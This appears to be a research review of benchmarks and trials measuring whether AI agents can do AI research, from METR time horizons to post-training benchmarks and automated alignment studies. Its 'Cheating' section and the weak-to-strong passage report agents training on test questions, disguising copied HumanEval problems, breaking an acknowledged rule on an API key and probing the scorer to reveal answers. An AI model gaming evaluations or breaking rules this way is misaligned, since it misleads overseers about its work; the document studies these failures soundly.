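In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI systems can replace skilled workers. A computer scores every task, which rules out most work that needs a judgement of quality. The agent doesn't have to coordinate with anybody, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for mistakes. METR itself had listed these differences between its tasks and real work. Witkin adds that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group. If ErnestScribbler's analysis is right, this problem affects the horizons more than the trend.

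Records from AI companies now allow a check of the first criticism. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend with a general index of AI capability gives task lengths, at the same success rate, that are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

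OpenAI published two sets of success rates in November 2026. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work estimated at two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work estimated at four to eight hours. METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons if each group of tasks counts as having a typical length of 2.8 or 5.7 hours:

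| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents got much better at long tasks but continued to fail at some short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in the data, and researchers may have given the agents harder work in October than in March. Even so, the 80% figures are consistent with Naam's observation that reliability on real work has improved much more slowly than the best-known charts imply. A company needs high reliability to leave an agent unsupervised, but it can already benefit from a 50% success rate if a person checks every result.

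METR has tried to make its tests more like research. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models were weaker when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

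The failure to design a single useful evaluation is striking because METR's staff design evaluations themselves and know what they need. Their standard is also demanding, and comparing the result with human ability would require knowing how many designs by capable people the same staff would accept if they didn't know who wrote them.

### Speeding up the training of a small model

Training speed is easier to measure than the quality of a research idea. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, volunteers try to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup achieved in 82 recorded steps.

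Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could reproduce these improvements. In each of the 19 tasks, the agent starts with the training script of one record and tries to match the next. The score is the share of the speedup that it recovers:

F = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes scores 0.5. Some agents got no help, while others got hints that ranged from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language) to a description like one in a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the reasoning models of early 2025 struggled to reproduce changes that people had already made, so implementing somebody else's idea was evidently difficult in itself for them. A newer model's score would be harder to interpret, since the records are public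 and may be in its training data.

In METR's own version of the test, models look for improvements that nobody has found yet. Six models started from the March 2026 record and could each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and on the model itself. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on checking. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many were not very original.

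To compare these gains with human work, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same gain the expenditure horizon. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. Estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys a speedup of about 1.3%, and $10,000 would buy about 4%, more than twice what the best agent achieved.

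People therefore still gained more than agents from a larger budget, as they had on RE-Bench, though this problem was much harder and the agents were much better. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed. In September 2026, METR used a budget version of the speedrun as one of the five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's speed test on a small training program gave far larger numbers, the highest being an average speedup of 52 times for Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not represent a real-world training speedup.

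How long people take to speed up code depends heavily on the starting code. On Anthropic's code, a skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup. That speedup is equivalent to about 139 successive gains of 1% (1.01¹³⁹ ≈ 4), so each gain takes about two to three and a half minutes. On the NanoGPT record, each 1% gain takes about 16 hours, roughly 300 to 550 times as long. The NanoGPT volunteers had already found the easy improvements, as engineers at a frontier company will have done for their most expensive training runs.

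The hardware also limits how much better code can speed up training. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training its largest model used 38% to 43% of the calculations per second that its chips could theoretically perform. Better code for the same calculations could therefore have made that run at most 2.6 times as fast. A 52-fold speedup would have required the chips to work at almost 20 times their maximum speed. A larger speedup than 2.6 times requires a method that needs fewer calculations, and such methods often help less on a large model than on a small one.

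Anthropic's test is better for comparing models with each other than with people, because the code and the checks stay the same. The speedup rose from 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to 52 times with Mythos Preview in under a year, which is a large improvement in optimising a well-defined program. Mythos Preview's speedup is also far greater than a skilled person achieves in a working day, but the test doesn't show how far a person would get in several weeks. The NanoGPT volunteers reached a 33-fold speedup over almost two years, on different code and with far more working time than Anthropic's human comparison allows.

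## Tests in which an agent trains a language model

A faster training script usually produces the same model sooner, whereas post-training changes what a model can do and is therefore closer to how AI companies improve their products. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents post-train small language models and measured how much the models improved.

### The task

In each run, the agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, ten hours and one H100, a GPU that Nvidia makes for AI work. The four base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The agent trains each of them separately for seven benchmarks, which makes 28 runs:

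- AIME 2025: competition mathematics
- GSM8K: school arithmetic in words
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers
- HumanEval: short Python functions
- BFCL: function calling, in which the model turns a request into an exact command for another program
- ArenaHard-Writing: creative writing
- HealthBench-Easy: an easier selection of conversations about health

GPT-5-mini grades the writing and health answers, and a program checks the rest.

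The agent receives no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It can search the web, download datasets, write any training script and run the scoring script any number of times. It must not train on the test questions, change the scoring script or fine-tune any model other than the one supplied. At the end, a second language model checks the agent's code for violations. If it finds one, the run receives the untrained model's score.

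### From 0% to 37.3% on HumanEval

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, had to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. It wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested Gemma on 20 problems before training it. Gemma solved none of them.

The agent then searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The script used LoRA, a method that saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The script also removed exercises that contained any of more than 70 function names from the test.

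The agent set its first training run to go through 203,178 examples twice, which was far too much for the time available. After five hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% done, with about nine hours to go. It then hit a time limit and stopped. The progress bar would have shown early on that the run needed almost 15 hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and the training finished.

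The new model wouldn't load because the training script hadn't saved a settings file that the scoring software needed, since Gemma 3 also handles images. The agent worked this out from the error message and copied the file from the original model. The trained model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. Another round of training, with 30,000 examples and two passes, raised this to 37.3%. The whole run took 104 turns and nine hours and 20 minutes, and using the agent's language model cost $4.62.

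Opus 4.5 was good at repairs here but poor at planning, spending more than half of its time on a job that could never have finished. The gain was still substantial, because the untrained Gemma model solved only 0.5% of HumanEval even when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in its prompt.

### How the combined score works

Rank and colleagues average an agent's results on each benchmark over the four base models and then combine the seven averages. The weight of benchmark i depends on how much ordinary post-training improves it:

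wᵢ = 1 / (instructᵢ − baseᵢ)

S = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the agent's average, baseᵢ is that of the untrained models and instructᵢ is that of the finished versions that the models' makers released. On AIME the makers gained only 27.5 points, against 83.5 on BFCL, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much. The table works this through for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026.

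| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Makers' versions | Weight | Weight × Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.2265 | 1.13 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.0904 | 0.71 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 0.0746 | 5.66 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 0.2246 | 5.73 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 0.0936 | 3.84 |
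| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 0.1841 | 3.46 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 0.1061 | 2.62 |
| Combined score | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | | 23.15 |

The last column adds up to 23.15, which matches the reported 23.2% apart from rounding.

Because each weight is the inverse of a gap, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points. The formula is therefore equivalent to:

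S = 7.5 + 43.6 × f

where f is the share of the gap between the untrained and the finished models that the agent closed, averaged over the seven benchmarks. For Opus 4.6, f is about 36%. This average hides large differences, from 9% on creative writing to 89% on function calling.

### What 23.2% means

The untrained models scored 7.5% partly because they often answered in the wrong format. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, but the untrained models got 8.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the combined score to 18.1%. This gain is about two-thirds of the improvement that Opus 4.6 achieved in ten hours per run.

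Opus 4.6's entire lead over prompting with examples comes from function calling. On the other six benchmarks together, Opus 4.6 scored 17.5 weighted points and prompting with examples scored 18.0. Its 25.5% on GPQA is about what guessing gives. The comparison slightly disadvantages the agent, because its models had to answer without examples on every benchmark except GSM8K, and a model that needs no examples is more useful. Still, the March result is mostly evidence that agents can teach a model to follow a format, and much weaker evidence that they can make it better at mathematics or science. A single benchmark supplied over a third of the best agent's gain, although Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the score as a measure of broad post-training competence.

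The makers' 51.1% is a demanding standard, but expert teams reached it with far more computing time than the agents get, and they wanted models that do many things well. Unlike RE-Bench, which gave people and agents the same task, PostTrainBench has no human participants, so nobody knows how well an engineer with one GPU would do in ten hours.

Scores rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, from November, scored 17.1%. The ranking of the top models in March was less certain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 21.4%, and the results of Opus 4.6 varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The later version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports 27.9% for the best agent.

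### Beating the makers at function calling

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of tool use, while Google's own finished version scores 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. The SmolLM3 result is in a way more impressive, because Hugging Face had trained its model for tool use. Rank and colleagues also list a win on GPQA, by 33% to 31%, but a two-point difference on 448 questions could easily be luck.

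An agent that trains a model for a single test has several advantages over a company's engineers. It can ignore abilities that the test doesn't measure. If Gemma loses the ability to write a letter or refuse a dangerous request while it learns function calling, its BFCL score stays the same. Google's engineers had to preserve all these abilities, and training that improves one often harms another. BFCL also tests a narrow skill, writing a command with exactly the right values, which a model can learn from a modest number of similar examples. The agent can also score each version of its model on the test questions and keep the best one, which slightly inflates the final score even if none of the questions are in the training data.

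Another reason for caution about the 89% is that the website hosting BFCL labels the evaluation data as "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. The judge found that it did so with three of the four base models, so the record with Gemma depends on the judge having been right that it didn't do so in that run. The general point is better supported, since Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on BFCL across all four models, from starting scores near zero.

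### The methods agents chose

Agents could use any training method, and all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning with automatic marking. They used GRPO, in which the model being trained writes several answers to each question and the training makes the better ones more likely. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after supervised fine-tuning. One run tried DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

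The agents differed more in the details. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two-thirds of cases. Opus 4.6 usually wrote three to eight versions of its training script, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Most of this effort went into improving the data and settings for the same basic method. That's a sensible use of ten hours, but the benchmark has so far produced little evidence about whether agents can invent a new training method.

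Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two to three hours. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, agents scored 10% to 12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 hardly improved after about five hours. They also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Agents on RE-Bench also struggled to turn extra time into better results.

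The scaffold greatly affected some models' scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but 7.7%, hardly better than no training, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and in Claude Code.

### Cheating

An audit of the newer agents flagged 23 cases of contamination, spread over five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, eight of which involved HumanEval. The agents contaminated their training data in four ways:

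- They loaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 GPQA questions ten times, and a comment in its code gave overfitting as the purpose.
- They copied test questions into their scripts as supposedly synthetic examples. In one case Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of HumanEval functions and left the rest of each problem unchanged.
- They looked up which test questions the model got wrong, or how the test grades answers, and wrote training examples to match. Opus 4.6 did this with BFCL, and Kimi K2.5 did it with HealthBench.
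- They used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the test. Opus 4.6 trained on one with problems from HumanEval.

These cases vary in seriousness. An honest engineer could easily miss the overlap in a public dataset. Renaming the functions is hard to explain except as an attempt to hide the copying. Writing examples to match the model's mistakes is close to normal practice, and whether it counts as cheating depends on how closely the new examples follow the test questions.

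After several failed attempts with Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 also submitted a model it hadn't trained, Alibaba's finished version, and said so in a note in its script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule it had acknowledged earlier. Some scoring scripts need a key for OpenAI's paid service, and agents are told not to use the key for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. At around seven hours, after a series of failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of its working memory by then.

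Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more inclined to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. Their data probably don't support that conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, and Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as most of the weaker agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. Kimi K2.5, which scored 10.3%, cheated on four different benchmarks in 28 runs, a rate at least as high.

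The judge, which runs on GPT-5.1 Codex, can miss violations and flag code that breaks no rules, so all of these counts are estimates. Its penalties also affect the scores. They may partly explain why the weaker Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.4% on HumanEval and Opus 4.6 only 24.7%, if most of Opus 4.6's HumanEval runs with some base models were given the untrained model's score. METR has had the same trouble scoring runs in which a model cheats.

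### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

The PostTrainBench team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make the benchmark harder to cheat. Version 1.2, from September, has a separate judge with its own rules on the use of paid services like OpenAI's. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model made worse by training now receives the untrained model's score. In March it kept its lower score, which is why Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2%, below the 7.5% for leaving the model untrained.

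Gao and colleagues list these official results for version 1.1. The last column uses the formula above because the scores for the untrained and finished models are the same as in March.

| Agent's language model | Score, version 1.1 | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | 60% |

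The models Opus 4.8 trained score almost 16 points higher than the untrained models with examples in the prompt. Even a perfect score on BFCL could explain only about seven of those points, so the trained models must also have done better on other benchmarks. Rank and colleagues had predicted in March that agents would reach around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching models to follow instructions and formats, and that further gains would be harder.

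One way past that point is distillation, in which the small model learns from a larger finished model's answers. The rules allow it as long as the larger model runs on the agent's own machine. In the published runs of Claude Fable 5, the agent used distillation for the health and writing benchmarks. Distillation is a legitimate method that companies also use, but Gao and colleagues point out that it can be a fairly simple way to raise a score. Much of the small model's skill then comes from people's earlier work on the larger one.

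GPT-5.4's score depends heavily on the set-up. It scored 20.2% in March. In two later studies, overlapping teams of researchers tested it on less powerful GPUs and with other settings. It scored 23.2% without extra instructions for the agent, and 26.2% and 26.9% with them. These differences are as large as those between successive generations of models in the table.

### A benchmark for reinforcement learning

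Supervised fine-tuning works well enough on PostTrainBench that agents can mostly avoid reinforcement learning. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets six tasks, at three levels of difficulty, that make reinforcement learning harder to avoid. At the lowest level, the agent trains a model on a fixed set of problems with rules for marking the answers. At the highest level, the model has to act in an environment while it learns, so the agent must build a system that lets the model try something, records what happened, trains the model on the record and then has the improved model try again. The benchmark logs every submission and every code change.

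The best result was on ALFWorld, a text game in which a model does household chores such as finding and cleaning an object. One agent raised a model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. The agent first used supervised fine-tuning, so that the model could play at all, and then GRPO on the model's own games. On DeepSearchQA, which tests web research, the best gain was 2.75 points, which is within measurement noise.

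Chen, Yang and colleagues tested five agent systems with six language models. The choice of language model had a large effect on the interactive tasks. Within one scaffold, changing the language model moved the gain from almost nothing to 78 percentage points. Across all six tasks, supervised methods usually produced the best final model, and live reinforcement learning did so only on ALFWorld.

The ALFWorld result is good evidence that an agent can build and run a complete reinforcement-learning system. It is weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed in doing so for other tasks. A game like ALFWorld can be played thousands of times quickly and has a clear result, while searching the web is slow and the answers are harder to mark.

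### Giving the agent a training manual

Agents might do badly at post-training because they lack practical knowledge that experienced engineers have. To test this, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, wrote some of that knowledge down and gave it to the agent as a set of procedures and scripts. There are four parts:

1. For data, the agent has to read the benchmark's scoring code before it decides on a format, and then check its examples for errors, duplicates and leaked test questions.
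2. For training, it must use one established software package. It starts with a small trial run and then trains all the weights, without LoRA.
3. For evaluation, it runs the real scoring script, looks at 15 random answers and decides whether the main fault lies in the data, the training or the format.
4. For planning, it keeps a log of every experiment and sets a goal for the next one.

The run with Gemma and HumanEval lost almost six hours to an oversized job, which is a good reason to require a small trial run.

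Yu and colleagues tested agents with and without the manual on PostTrainBench, using an H20, a less powerful GPU than the H100.

| Agent | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21% | 26.94% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71% | 23.35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13% | 19.58% |

All three agents improved, and the weakest gained the most. Brilliantov and colleagues found a similar pattern on Kaggle competitions, where an elaborate scaffold helped mainly a small model. The gain also comes from the people who wrote the manual, so it doesn't mean that the agents became better researchers.

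It is less clear which parts of the manual matter. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% with no manual and 32.6% with the full one. Removing only the training part lowered the score to 20.2%, and removing only the evaluation or only the planning part lowered it to about 24%, so three of the incomplete manuals did worse than no manual. The parts may depend on each other, or scores may vary a lot from run to run, which seems likely with just seven benchmarks and one base model. The error logs are firmer evidence that the evaluation part matters, since 22.8% of the agent's evaluation commands failed without it, compared with 7.6% with the full manual.

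Yu and colleagues also sorted the agents' actions and counted how often each kind came before an improvement. An improvement followed in 8 of 26 cases when the agent found data that resembled the benchmark, in 7 of 31 when it changed the model's answer template, and in 1 of 35 when it used DPO. Most experiments brought no improvement. On Qwen3-4B, for example, the agent with the full manual trained and tested a model 111 times and kept seven improvements. The successful actions mainly bring the training data closer to the test, which fits the explanation for the function-calling result.

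### Training an agent to train models

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on records of successful post-training to see whether the models could learn the skill. Unlike giving an agent a manual, fine-tuning changes the agent's own weights.

Gao and colleagues needed many practice tasks, so they built a program that turns research papers into such tasks. The program found 547 candidates in papers from seven conferences and a public collection of tests. Agents located the data and got the scoring code running for 315 of them. The group removed tests whose scores were unstable or didn't separate strong models from weak ones, which left 281 tasks. Stronger models worked on these tasks for up to five hours each. The group kept the 324 sessions that avoided typical mistakes and produced a better model, and split them into 1,240 training examples.

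The larger of the two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 13.08% on PostTrainBench before this training and 29.95% after it. GPT-5.5 scored 27.80% in the same set-up. Part of the change came from better reliability, as the model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 settings before the training and in all 28 afterwards. Its experiments also improved on what it already had more often than GPT-5.5's did (35% against 21%).

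The new skill is uneven, as results on PostTrainBench-Lite show. OpenAI introduced this shorter version of the benchmark with GPT-5.6. It has 12 settings and a five-hour limit, and its score is the share of the gap closed, capped at 100% for each setting. The fine-tuned model closed 95% of the gap on BFCL and none of it on AIME. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure on AIME to their selection of records. Few sessions on hard mathematics had led to a better model, so hardly any were left to train on.

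Gao and colleagues made one part of the job easier for every agent in the evaluation by downloading datasets that other agents had used in published runs. The practice tasks also closely resemble those of PostTrainBench. Even so, an open model of moderate size learned from the records of only 324 sessions to post-train smaller models about as well as GPT-5.5 does. Gao and colleagues have not yet used this model to train its own successor.

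## Trials of agents running whole research projects

In the post-training benchmarks, people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agent only had to raise the score. A researcher also has to form hypotheses, decide which experiments would test them, recognise when an approach has failed and write up the findings. Several groups have given agents most or all of this work. The agents did well when they could use an automatic score to check whether an idea had worked, and much worse when experts on the research question judged a finished paper.

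### The AI Scientist and peer review

The Japanese company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents it as the first fully automated system for producing whole research papers, at about $15 each. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) divides its work into four stages:

1. A language model proposes hypotheses and methods, starting from a description of the problem and some existing code.
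2. The system writes and runs the experiments, compares the results with a baseline and refines the code.
3. It analyses the results and draws the figures and tables.
4. It writes the paper, from the abstract to the references.

A language model then reviews the paper, following the guidelines of a machine-learning conference.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an independent test of the system, with GPT-4o as its language model. The topic was saving energy in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The researchers first had to write working code for an experiment, code for the graphs, and two starting ideas, although they had expected to give the system only a research question.

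Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One that did run was meant to save energy, but it used more computing power, and the reported improvement was in accuracy. The system labelled micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as a new idea. Several papers contained invented numbers, and some had missing figures or placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They still considered it remarkable that a system could produce a complete paper for $6 to $15 and 3.5 hours of a person's time.

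*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the second version needs no code template. It tries several versions of an experiment and branches out from the best ones. This is the tree search that did no better than Karpathy's simple loop on FML-bench. With the organisers' permission, Sakana AI submitted unedited papers from this version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and higher than those of 55% of the papers by people. Sakana then withdrew it, as planned.

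*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later described the system in *Nature*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, Sakana had submitted three papers, which people had picked from the system's output, and none met the main conference's standard. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At a 70% rate, about two of three average submissions would be accepted, so one acceptance out of three is not impressive, although three papers are too few to estimate a rate.

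Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, with varying amounts of human input. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research. People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript and answer the reviewers.

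*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-generated papers are also cheap, and a company can report its acceptances without mentioning its rejections. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). At $15 each, the 20 papers would cost $300.

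### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The trial used an automatic score instead of reviewers. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with about 500 million weights and a student about eight times as large. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and predicts which one people prefer. The teacher labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student has to learn as much as possible from them. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

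PGR = (a_student − a_teacher) / (a_ceiling − a_teacher)

where a_student is the student's accuracy after this training, a_teacher is the teacher's accuracy, and a_ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and a student that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

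Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours. They shared code and findings, and their best method reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This is a strong result, but the agents had advantages over the two people. Even at ten hours a day, the people would have worked 140 hours in a week, less than a fifth of the agents' total. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and used their results on the test questions to guide their search, so some of the 0.97 may be luck.

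Unlimited submissions also allowed cheating. An agent could change its answer to one test question, submit again and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and stopped using the teacher. On a programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified the entries involved.

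Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered only about three times as much of the gap as the people had, compared with more than four times with directions. But the agents did worse when the guidance was detailed, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

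On other tasks, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in programming. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which idea this was. The announcement calls it the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. That method compares the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences to estimate which labels are probably wrong, then trains on corrected labels. Sonnet's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. If Wen and colleagues are right, the failure is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97, and Anthropic has not published a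 production test of that method.

### Repairing ten alignment failures

A follow-up study in August 2026 applied the same approach to bad behaviour in language models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

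For each of three to five benchmarks, the agents' score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, c₁ to cₙ:

S = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks scores about 25%. If it doesn't improve the model on one of them, it scores zero, however well it does on the others. A method also fails if it significantly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

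For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also helped models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They beat no training in almost all of a set of simulated conversations that were designed to provoke bad behaviour and had not been used to select the methods. These checks make the result much more convincing than a high score on the original benchmarks would. A second model monitored the agents and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

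The study also included 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored methods, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, which suggests that training methods are hard to get right without trying them out.

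Giving the agents one of the human ideas to start from made no clear difference across 30 runs with an idea and 30 without. The agents still relied on human research, because each of these runs began with a survey of published methods. A single sycophancy run without the survey scored 20.7%, compared with 29.4% with it. The agents' methods were also mostly conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier work.

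Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score to 65% in an audit that covered all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This is a better result on a production model than the one in April, perhaps because the agent developed its solution on that model instead of transferring it from a small one. But the agent was optimising the same audit score, so the 65% isn't an independent measure, and the released model had to do far more than avoid these ten failures.

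Both trials used problems with a clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research also involves tasks where people cannot easily tell good work from bad. On these tasks, agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Quick improvement on benchmarks is little evidence that agents would do these tasks well.

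### Unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions without an automatic score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, then asked those authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

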